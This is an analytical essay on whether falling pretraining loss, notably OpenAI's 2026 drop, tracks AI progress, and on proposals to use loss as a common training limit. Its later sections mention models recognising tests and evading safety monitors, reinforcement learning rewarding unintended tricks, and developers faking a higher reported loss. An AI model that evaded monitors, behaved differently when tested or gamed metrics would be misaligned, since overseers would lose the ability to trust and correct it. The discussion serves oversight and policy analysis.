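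The organisers have tried to address this in their rules. In 2023, participants could add unlimited text from a model only if that model had trained only on a BabyLM corpus. In 2025, a new track let much stronger teacher models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, correct a student model's writing or produce text for it. The teacher's output counted toward the student's 100 million words, but the text the teacher had trained on did not. Despite the stronger teachers, entries in that track generally scored lower than those in the ordinary one.

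Kim and colleagues' distillation avoids the problem because their teachers were trained on only the same 200 million tokens. Whether the teacher's training data should count depends on what someone wants to know. A company that already has the teacher can train its next model on less text. But in a new scientific field, where no model has learned the subject yet, a method that relies on a knowledgeable teacher would not work.

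### Racing to one validation loss

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest in data-limited training. Entrants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. The baseline, in February 2026, was a regularised model with a loss of 3.402 that took 47 minutes to train on eight Nvidia H100 chips. By late April, the record for runs of up to an hour was 3.195. The record in the track with almost no compute limit was 3.001, using about 350 times as much chip time as the baseline. Roughly half of the total improvement therefore required very little extra computation.

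Some of the 20 entries in the one-hour table improved on the previous record by only 0.002 or 0.003. If contestants try 20 changes that make no real difference, and chance moves each result by about 0.002, the best of the 20 will typically look about 0.004 better than it is. Repeating the run with new seeds would expose this kind of luck, but not a change that lowers the loss on this validation set and on little else. Detecting that would require testing on fresh text or a set of tasks. Q Labs calls it an open question whether the winning methods work at larger scale.

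The NanoGPT speedrun, which inspired Slowrun, has the opposite constraint, since text is plentiful and time is scarce. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* defines the task as training a network to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, using eight H100s. The target matches a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the record from 45 minutes to under two and a half. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) puts it at 81.2 seconds by May 2026. djdumpling's team tried dozens of ideas that failed before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds. Wang (2026) reported 77.34 seconds in June, about 35 times as fast as the original 45 minutes. AI agents now compete too, and Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two that beat the human record in a related track.

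Almost all of this gain came from doing less arithmetic. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes only a factor of about 1.1 to everything else, including better use of the chips. It puts the efficiency gain at a factor of 1.6 a year, treating the contest as a summary of progress since GPT-2 came out in 2019. The contest began in 2024, and a thirtyfold gain in two years would be more than fivefold a year. The slower rate is more sensible for the field because many entries adapted ideas that researchers had published earlier, but the contest's records don't show in which years the progress was made.

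The records are weaker evidence about large models. Gains were only slightly smaller in a version of the contest with a model about three times the size and in runs with 1.5 billion parameters. But Jordan has said that some of the winning changes are unlikely to scale, and a learning-rate schedule tuned precisely for one small model may not help another. One accepted change gives each chip only the first 2,048 tokens of each document. This steadies the training of a small model with a short context, but would not suit a developer who wants a model to handle whole books, because it discards everything after the first few pages.

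### Estimates of algorithmic progress

One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to measure how much less compute it takes to reach a given loss than it used to. For the best-known estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI used the published results of hundreds of models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed perplexity fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

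In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, such as newer activation functions, normalisation and optimizers. Most of these saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but a model with all the innovations together was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline. Including estimates from other papers for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts brought the total to about 76-fold.

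Much of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. The old baseline was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of about 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach about 4.4. The two curves have different exponents, as in the invented example, so the multiple keeps growing as the target loss falls.

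Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 compute budgets and included the 2022 Chinchilla rule, under which developers increase training text in step with model size instead of putting most of the extra compute into size. The table gives the combined gain from 2012 to 2023 at three budgets. The middle figure comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

| Training compute (operations) | Total gain | Gain per year |
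|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | about 20× | 1.3× |
| $10^{18}$ | 155× | 1.6× |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3,360× | 2.1× |

At the largest budget, the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At the smallest budget, algorithms improved less than hardware did, since Moore's law would give about a 32-fold improvement in ten years.

Ho and colleagues had tested this possibility with versions of their model in which the scaling exponents improved over time. The effect looked negligible, and they left it out of their main results. The historical record may be poorly suited to detecting it, because the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. A gain that rises with compute therefore looks much the same as one that rises with time.

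*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) seems to go too far in treating the case for scale dependence as conclusive. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 3,360 figure depends on extending the scaling curve across several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference in exponents by 25%, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multiples are much less certain.

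If they are right, small experiments can miss the most valuable ideas. A method slightly worse than its rival at 124 million parameters would lose the speedrun, even if it would be much better at a thousand times the size.

The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of target. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs. But each of the same models is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of improvement against that reference is zero.

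Estimates of compute savings may also depend on the chosen level of performance when they use test scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much the compute needed to reach a given level of benchmark ability falls each year. Its main method assumes that the saving is the same at every level, though the paper acknowledges in an appendix that it may be larger at some levels than at others.

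### Better methods or better text?

A fixed loss is also an awkward way to measure improvements in training data, because filtering out poor web pages might make a model more useful but worse at predicting the web. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress might be due to better data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of text. He thinks developers have mainly given them wider and better text.

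In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han measured how far improvements in data and model recipes reduce the compute needed for a given benchmark score. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

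The measured gain from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give. The separate gains overlap, as they did for the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues combined, so it is risky to quote either one as a share of the total.

The ranking of datasets also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored well below a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most of the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions in everyday English, so what a model learned from patents does little to raise its score. In one case, the model with the lower loss also had the lower benchmark score. At the largest budget, the NeoX recipe predicted held-out educational web pages better than the older GPT-2 recipe but scored below it on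 the benchmarks. Patel and Han think noise in the benchmarks may explain this.

They also doubt that the twelvefold gain from data would hold for frontier models. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model can learn from far more text, and strict filtering might leave so little that it would have to train on the same documents dozens of times.

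## What falling loss says about the pace of progress

Each new base model combines better methods, better training text and more computation, and the loss curve of a company's successive models shows the combined effect. OpenAI's curve bends sharply downward in 2026. It is much less clear that AI progress as a whole has sped up by the same amount, because the curve covers few models and one kind of text.

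METR's estimate of the bend comes from Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the company's held-out code against the models' release dates. Their fitted line, which leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, has two straight pieces that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take OpenAI less than five months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.

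Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has replaced its single ratio with a range, and now puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Thirteen points are too few to estimate two slopes very precisely, and they may represent fewer than 13 pretraining runs. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share one base model, as their nearly equal losses suggest, o1 and o3 lengthen the flat part of the curve without adding evidence about pretraining.

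The slow part of the line also averages two different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and then hardly moved for more than two years. The fall in 2026 is at most about twice as fast as that first drop. The same points could be described as two steep falls with a plateau between them, in which case the plateau needs explaining as much as the recent fall does.

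### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

Written in terms of compute $C$, a standard scaling law is

$$L = E + kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the floor and $k$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. If compute grows at a steady exponential rate $g$, the speed at which loss falls is

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \alpha\, g\,(L - E).$$

Since $\alpha$ and $g$ are constant and $L - E$ keeps shrinking, the loss should fall by less each year, but OpenAI's loss fell by more each year.

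To make loss fall seven times faster from the same starting point, a developer would have to multiply $g$ by seven, which raises the yearly growth factor to the seventh power. A company that had been tripling its compute every year would have to increase it about 2,200-fold a year, which is faster than anyone can buy chips. Better methods can make up some of the difference, because a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss has the same effect as doubling the compute. Researchers call the combination of compute and these efficiency gains effective compute. A new architecture or a better training mix can also change the constants, in which case the old curve no longer applies.

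### How the floor changes the reading

The effective compute that a given fall in loss represents depends on how far the loss stands above the floor:

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With an exponent of 0.05, a 0.03 fall in loss is equivalent to increasing compute about 8 times if the loss starts 0.30 above the floor, and about 87 times if it starts 0.15 above.

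The table applies the formula to a fall in loss from 0.90, about where OpenAI's early reasoning models stood, to 0.76. The second column shows how fast effective compute would have been growing before 2026, given a fall of 0.022 a year from 0.90. The floors and exponents are assumptions.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth before 2026 (exponent 0.05) | Fall from 0.90 to 0.76 (exponent 0.05) | Same fall (exponent 0.10) |
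|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6× | 29× | 5× |
| 0.30 | 2.1× | 200× | 14× |
| 0.50 | 3.0× | 5,500× | 74× |
| 0.60 | 4.3× | 290,000× | 540× |

Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year across the field. In the first three rows, OpenAI's effective compute grew more slowly than that, even before counting any improvement in methods. So unless the floor is high, OpenAI's pretraining was well behind the field's trend before 2026, and some of the steep fall in loss could be OpenAI catching up. If the floor is around 0.60, growth in compute adequately explains the slow years, and the recent gain is very large.

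The loss floor for real code can't be zero, so with an exponent of 0.05 the gain must be more than 29-fold. Doubling the exponent lowers that minimum to about fivefold. We therefore can't tell from the sevenfold change in slope alone how much more effective the training has become.

### Two years of improvements arriving together

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that widely known facts about OpenAI explain most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then took advantage of a compute overhang, meaning computing capacity that had grown faster than the company's training runs.

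The timing is plausible. gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and the largest training runs are estimated by outsiders to take three to four months, so OpenAI could have fitted in a larger run or several overlapping ones. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR's post for leaving it out.

This explanation needs no new cause and accounts for both the plateau and the fall. It also implies a lower underlying rate. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in a little over four years, or 0.05 to 0.06 a year. If the recent fall is mostly a backlog, that average is a better guide to the next few years than 0.156 a year.

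Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki's post, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), notes the steep acceleration in 2026 and says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Those advances would come after the acceleration had begun. This timing doesn't rule out that AI has already contributed, but it gives no reason to credit AI with most of the fall in loss so far.

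Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, since a backlog at OpenAI should not affect it. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, and can be compared with OpenAI's in shape but not in height. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

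That is roughly what gw's account would predict for a company with less of a backlog. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster, which OpenAI's delayed work can't explain. Something common to both companies, such as larger training runs or help from AI, probably contributed. It is hard to judge how much, because the two curves are in different units and one shows only a faint acceleration.

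### Could the measurement have produced the bend?

Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact, and several things could have produced one. The easiest to locate is the change of tokenizer that Mowshowitz mentions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries, and GPT-4o introduced one with about 200,000. If the newer tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 per GPT-4 token. The slope before 2026 would then be roughly 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, and the ratio of the slopes would drop to between 4 and 5.

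So an uncorrected tokenizer change could exaggerate the bend, but the switch that came with GPT-4o in 2024 was too early to have created it. OpenAI would have had to switch tokenizers again in early 2026 to do that.

Ord's objection that newer models train more heavily on code is more serious. Suppose a developer raises the share of code in its training text from 10% to 40%, and that the penalty for limited code data starts at 0.20, with a data exponent of 0.3. Four times as much code cuts the penalty to 0.13. The loss on code therefore falls by about 0.07, half of the drop from 0.90 to 0.76, with no improvement in method and no extra text overall. The model would be better at predicting code, but it might be slightly worse at predicting everything else.

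Raschka takes OpenAI's curve as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, and expects some future gains to come from "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". When Patel and Han compared datasets from different years, they used benchmark scores rather than loss on a fixed text because the training data varied. OpenAI's 13 models almost certainly differ in their training data too.

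Ivanov has the best evidence against Ord's objection, because the regression on open reasoning models gave about the same yearly gain at fixed loss on code as on other text. Suppose that a growing emphasis on code lowers the loss on code by an extra $s$ each year without making models generally more able. A new model with the same code loss as an old one would then be weaker than its loss implies. The estimated yearly gain would shrink from $b$ to

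$$b_{\text{code}} = b - a s,$$

where $a$ is the number of index points that go with one unit of loss. On web text, where there is no such bias, the estimate should be clearly higher. Ivanov found no such gap.

The matching regressions are better evidence than the strong correlations between losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data, since two quantities can be perfectly correlated while one falls twice as fast as the other. But the regressions describe open-weight models released up to July 2026, and OpenAI may have changed its training mix more abruptly than open developers did. OpenAI's curve is also based on a single codebase, and Ivanov found that losses on individual datasets did not always agree so well.

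The size of the held-out set is probably a smaller problem. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on one token has a standard deviation of 1 nat. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.01 nats over 10,000 independent tokens and about 0.003 over 100,000. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the true error is larger, but random error is still unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14 spread over several successive models. A small set is more likely to mislead because it is narrow. If most of the files came from a few projects, one model's familiarity with the tools those projects use could shift the average.

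### Contamination and drift

Contamination occurs when held-out text, or a near-copy of it, gets into the training data. If a model had memorised 5% of the test files and its loss on those files fell from 0.80 to 0.05, its average loss would drop by almost 0.04. This can happen even with private code. Engineers copy functions between projects and companies release parts of their code to the public, so a developer who keeps every test file out of training may still train on near-copies of those files.

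Drift is a change over time in how well a fixed text suits the models being tested. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports GPT-3.5's loss on its "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that the company scored its old models on a newer set. If the code in that set is recent, GPT-3.5 had to predict the names of libraries and functions that did not exist when its training data ended. Later models could have read the public documentation. If such names make up 1% of the tokens, and knowing them lowers the loss on each by 3 nats, the average loss falls by 0.03 nats per token.

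That reduction in loss appears when a model's training data first reaches the period in which the programmers wrote the code, so drift could produce something like a bend. Drift could also make loss on an old test set understate a new model's progress, because a model trained mostly on current code may have had little training on the outdated style.

Ivanov avoided contamination by using only text written after every model's knowledge cutoff. Drift is still possible, because the oldest model has the longest gap between its training data and the test. A developer can also avoid contamination by regularly replacing the test set, but must then rescore the old models each time to keep the results comparable over time. A company can't rescore a retired model if it didn't keep the parameters.

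### Loss and ability sped up at different times

Even if the fall in loss is entirely real, it is a poor measure of how fast ability improves. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while measured abilities rose greatly and at an increasing rate. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began climbing about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's models, whose loss was flat at the time, were responsible for the change.

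Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

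In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss started to fall quickly, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a break in trend at that time. On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed a possible explanation. Models differ in the quality of the base model and in how effectively they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so better use of tokens can raise scores without lowering loss. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and mainly in pretraining since.

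This could well be right, and it fits the WeirdML result. But it requires a coincidence, because the index would keep rising at a steady rate only if gains from using more tokens slowed by about as much as gains from pretraining sped up. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its reports. It is also possible that a given fall in loss on OpenAI's code raises the index by less than people assume.

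A METR assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. nostalgebraist doubts this and suggests that the cause may instead be large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. If so, each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice.

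Neither explanation of Anthropic's scores depends on loss, and both concern a change of about twofold. Claiming from METR's sevenfold figure that AI is improving seven times faster goes well beyond the evidence from tests of ability.

### Measurements that would settle it

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, bigger training runs explain the fall in loss. If they lie well below it, better methods or better training text must have helped. OpenAI would also need to give the date of each pretraining run and say which models came from the same run.

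A position below the curve would still not show whether the gains came from gw's backlog or from research done by AI. To tell them apart, OpenAI could retrain small models with its main improvements removed one at a time, and report when researchers first found each improvement and how much AI contributed. If the gains came from a backlog, the fall should also slow in 2027 as OpenAI uses it up. Another year at 0.156 would be strong evidence against the backlog explanation, unless OpenAI had also greatly increased its compute.

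The objections about measurement are easier to test. OpenAI could score the same 13 models on several kinds of fresh text: private code from other companies, news, medical notes and fiction. Scoring in bits per byte would remove the tokenizer problem. A bend on code alone would support Ord, while a similar bend on every kind of text would make both the shift towards code and the small test set unlikely explanations. To test for contamination and drift, OpenAI could break down its existing losses by file and by the date the code was written. Memorisation should show up as very large gains on a few files, and drift as larger gains on code written after the older models' training data ended.

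To estimate the floor, OpenAI could train models of different sizes with its current recipe and fit a scaling law to their losses on this test set. The fit would give a floor and an exponent for that recipe, with some margin of error, and would narrow the wide range of compute multiples.

Testing METR's explanation for why ability shows no break requires a different experiment. Researchers would give successive OpenAI models the same tasks with no written reasoning and a strict limit on output, then repeat the test with larger limits. If the explanation is right, scores under the strict limit should start rising faster in early 2026, and the benefit from longer outputs should have grown mostly before then.

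## What happens when loss becomes a target or a limit

OpenAI and Anthropic presumably collected most of their published losses to guide their own research, so distorting them would mainly have misled their own researchers. The incentives change once somebody rewards a developer for a low loss or forbids it to train a model below a certain loss. A developer with a target wants the lowest loss it can get, while a developer under a limit wants to report a high loss and still have a strong model.

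In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law extends this to any measure that people turn into a target. How much less reliable loss would become as a measure of progress depends on who is optimising it and what they want.

### Four ways a measure can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms behind the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

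Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held over a measure's ordinary range fails at unusual values. This happened in the mixture-of-experts models that Nakamura and colleagues trained. Beyond a certain number of experts, the loss kept falling while mathematics scores got worse. A developer who had tested only smaller numbers of experts would have kept adding more.

Causal Goodhart occurs when loss and ability move together because something else drives both. Training a bigger model on more text usually lowers the loss and raises test scores. If a team instead lowers the model's loss on the company's code by training on more code in the same house style, the model may learn the style without getting better at programming.

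Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. Suppose a developer buys training text and pays each supplier by how much their text lowers the held-out loss. Suppliers then earn the most by finding text that resembles the held-out set, whether or not a model can learn anything else from it.

Regressional Goodhart requires only that candidates be selected by their scores. Each score reflects both real quality and error, so the top-scoring candidate has usually benefited from luck as well as quality. This happens even when everyone is honest and no values are extreme.

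### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose a team trains 100 variants of a model and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Each variant's measured advantage over the average, $y$, is the sum of a true advantage $t$ and noise from the random seed. If both are roughly normally distributed, the expected true advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid y] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_n^2}\, y,$$

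where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the true differences and $\sigma_n$ that of the noise. When the two are equal, the fraction is one half, so about half of the winner's apparent lead is real.

If both standard deviations are 0.004 nats, the winner will typically look 0.014 nats better than average but really be 0.007 better. Of the 100 variants, the one that is truly best would be about 0.010 nats better than average, so the team gets 70% of the available improvement and overestimates its gain by a factor of two.

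Selection exaggerates the gain here but doesn't eliminate it. With 10,000 variants instead of 100, the winner's real advantage would rise to about 0.011, and half of its apparent lead would still be real. That share is much smaller when the noise is larger than the true differences, falling to a tenth if the noise is three times as large. A team near the end of a long project, with only tiny improvements left to find, could easily be in that position.

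The team can correct for lucky seeds by retraining the leading variants with new seeds. It did not select the new runs for their results, so their average gives a fair estimate of each variant's loss.

New seeds don't narrow the gap between loss and ability, though. In the 26-model experiment by Bertsch and colleagues, pretraining loss explained 29% of the variation in long-text scores. At that level, a team that chose the design with the lowest loss could expect about 54% (the square root of 0.29) of the improvement it would get by choosing by the scores themselves, even if it measured loss more precisely.

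### Years of selection on one test set

Researchers who reuse one held-out set for years might end up with models that do well on that set and little else. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this worry on image recognition models in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and researchers had competed on the same test photographs for years. The team gathered new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and scored existing models on them.

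Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and improvements on the old photographs came with somewhat larger improvements on the new ones. If years of selection had fitted the models to the old test set, the later gains should have been smaller on new data. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder.

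The harm can stay small partly because the apparent gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. Among 100 equally good candidates, the luckiest will typically look 2.5 standard errors better than it is, and among 10,000 it will look 3.9 better. If a held-out text is long enough to give a standard error of 0.003 nats, going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the illusory gain only from about 0.008 to 0.012 nats.

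This result gives some reason to trust model rankings on new text of the same kind. It doesn't show that a lower loss means more ability, because the experiment only tested new photographs from the same source. The experiment also predates automated search, in which one program can make more attempts in a weekend than a research group once made in months.

### Agents that search for lower loss

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program of this kind, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes and measures bits per byte on held-out text. The agent keeps the edit if the figure has fallen, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The held-out text and the scoring code are in a separate file that the agent may not change.

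Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a 12-layer model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss, all of which Karpathy reported also helped a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The target in that contest is an average score on a set of tasks, so the gain carried over to a larger model and to a measure other than loss.

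This is encouraging, but the larger model had only twice as many layers and was still tiny by commercial standards. The NanoGPT speedrun, where Prime Intellect's agents beat a human record, also uses small models. We can't tell from either result how many of an agent's discoveries would still work at the size of a frontier model.

Unlike unrelated attempts, an agent's edits can also accumulate small gains that exist only on one test text, because each accepted edit becomes the starting point for the next. A developer can catch this by keeping a second held-out text away from the agent, scoring the final model on it once, and also testing the model on some tasks.

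Good ideas that the agent rejects are harder to catch. A five-minute run on a small model can miss methods that gain most of their advantage at large scale, as the Transformer does in the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues. These missed ideas don't appear in the record of accepted changes, so they could well be a bigger drawback of automated search than false gains.

### The proposal for common limits

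Pachocki wants developers to use loss to decide when to stop. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central paragraph of this proposal. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and concedes that developers may not be testing for them today. Pachocki also expects the main auditing methods to get worse over that range, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

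Under the proposal, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack each other's safety cases (the written arguments that a model is safe to use) before anyone first uses one. They would also commit to a series of common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

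A limit on loss applies however much of the research AI does. If agents start making most of the discoveries, we will learn little about the next model by counting researchers or chips, but its loss will still reflect what the agents have found. A developer can also apply the limit early, whereas it can get a test score only after building the model. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from far smaller runs, so a company could often tell before starting a run whether it would cross the limit, and could stop a run that reached the limit sooner than expected.

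Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped that the field would agree to common limits. Mowshowitz reports that Altman linked the idea to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits under many possible schemes. Neither they nor Pachocki gave a number for the first limit.

### Whose loss counts

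Davidmanheim is the account of David Manheim, known for the four Goodhart mechanisms. His first complaint was about tokenizers. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A limit on the raw figures would therefore stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees answered that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. Manheim accepts that the wording leaves room for an adjustment, but thinks people who propose a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why it needs changing to be fair.

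A limit based on raw published losses would work badly. A common limit of 0.70 nats per token would have forbidden Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with a reported loss of 0.279, and every later Claude model, while still allowing OpenAI's 2026 models. Tokenizers can't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's would have to use almost three times as many tokens for the same text. The two companies also measure loss on different data.

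A common limit therefore needs a common text and a unit such as bits per byte. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI development. Assembling the text is probably that easy, but getting rival companies to accept it may be harder, because the choice of text affects who reaches the limit first. Lourie and colleagues found that switching the held-out text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better on a given task.

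Small errors would matter less. Companies could tolerate a mistake of 0.01 nats, which equals about three weeks of progress at the rate METR fitted to OpenAI's losses in 2026. They would certainly argue about an uncorrected 5% difference in token counts, which at a loss of 0.70 equals nearly three months.

### Why a limit is easier to defeat than a target

A team that aims for a low loss and gets a misleading one ends up with a disappointing model, so it has its own reasons to look for the mistake. If a company is instead limited in how low its model's loss may go, it gains from an error that makes the loss look higher, and somebody outside has to find that error. Leaked test text lowers a model's loss, so a company under such a limit would be keen to prevent leaks.

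*Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Kaplan, who objects that a company can make its reported loss worse without weakening the model. Kaplan grants that companies could also game a benchmark index, but says they would lose more by doing so. That seems right for models sold to customers, who compare them by their scores. It is less obvious for models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones a limit most needs to cover.

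Manheim argues that the loss of a base model is harder to Goodhart than most other plausible metrics, except when someone deliberately sabotages the measurement. That exception makes his view compatible with the previous one, despite their apparent disagreement. Loss is fairly reliable as a target because developers can't easily fake a low loss on fresh text, but it is less reliable as a limit because a high loss is much easier to fake.

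Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit is a concrete number. They would want either good faith from the companies or competent technical auditors with access to the training code and data. They also expect honest disputes, since companies change their training methods for ordinary engineering reasons and some changes affect the loss. They hope auditors would notice the egregious cases and the standard would improve over time. This works only if someone has the authority to rule on such cases, and Pachocki does not say who that would be.

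### What companies would do instead of pretraining

A company could obey the rule and still put its effort into reinforcement learning, which barely affects the loss. Kaplan expects companies under a cap to do this and thinks it may be the more dangerous path. According to Faisal, Kaplan's concern includes a shift toward smaller base models with heavier post-training.

One danger is that reinforcement learning can reward tricks the developers did not intend and would not want. Kaplan also presents worsening alignment scores, which he calls only "suggestive evidence". The argument does not depend heavily on these scores, because it would be enough that monitoring methods have to work on the finished model and that a cap would direct more of the industry's effort to the stage that changes that model most.

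If this is right, a cap could make the condition for lifting it harder to meet. Pachocki would lift the cap once people can monitor models well enough, but in the meantime companies would train models ever harder with the method that Kaplan considers riskier. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could already turn current base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely go on to build smarter AI despite the cap.

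Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, similarly warned that new laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to stronger AI. By then companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering, and evidence was growing that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Then in 2026 pretraining losses fell faster than they had for years. A rule that covered either stage alone would have missed one of these changes, so there is a good case for measuring both, even when one seems unimportant.

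### Kaplan's alternative

When Pachocki's post came out, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred tests of ability but had not named a concrete metric. Kaplan's reply includes several. As Faisal describes the scheme, companies would track a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They would also test directly whether models can evade safety monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders cannot use.

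The monitor tests have the clearest advantage over loss because they measure the danger directly. A developer has a reason to stop if its model can evade the monitors, whatever the model's loss, and the case for stopping at a loss of 0.70 is weaker if no model can. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and Pachocki expects this to become more common.

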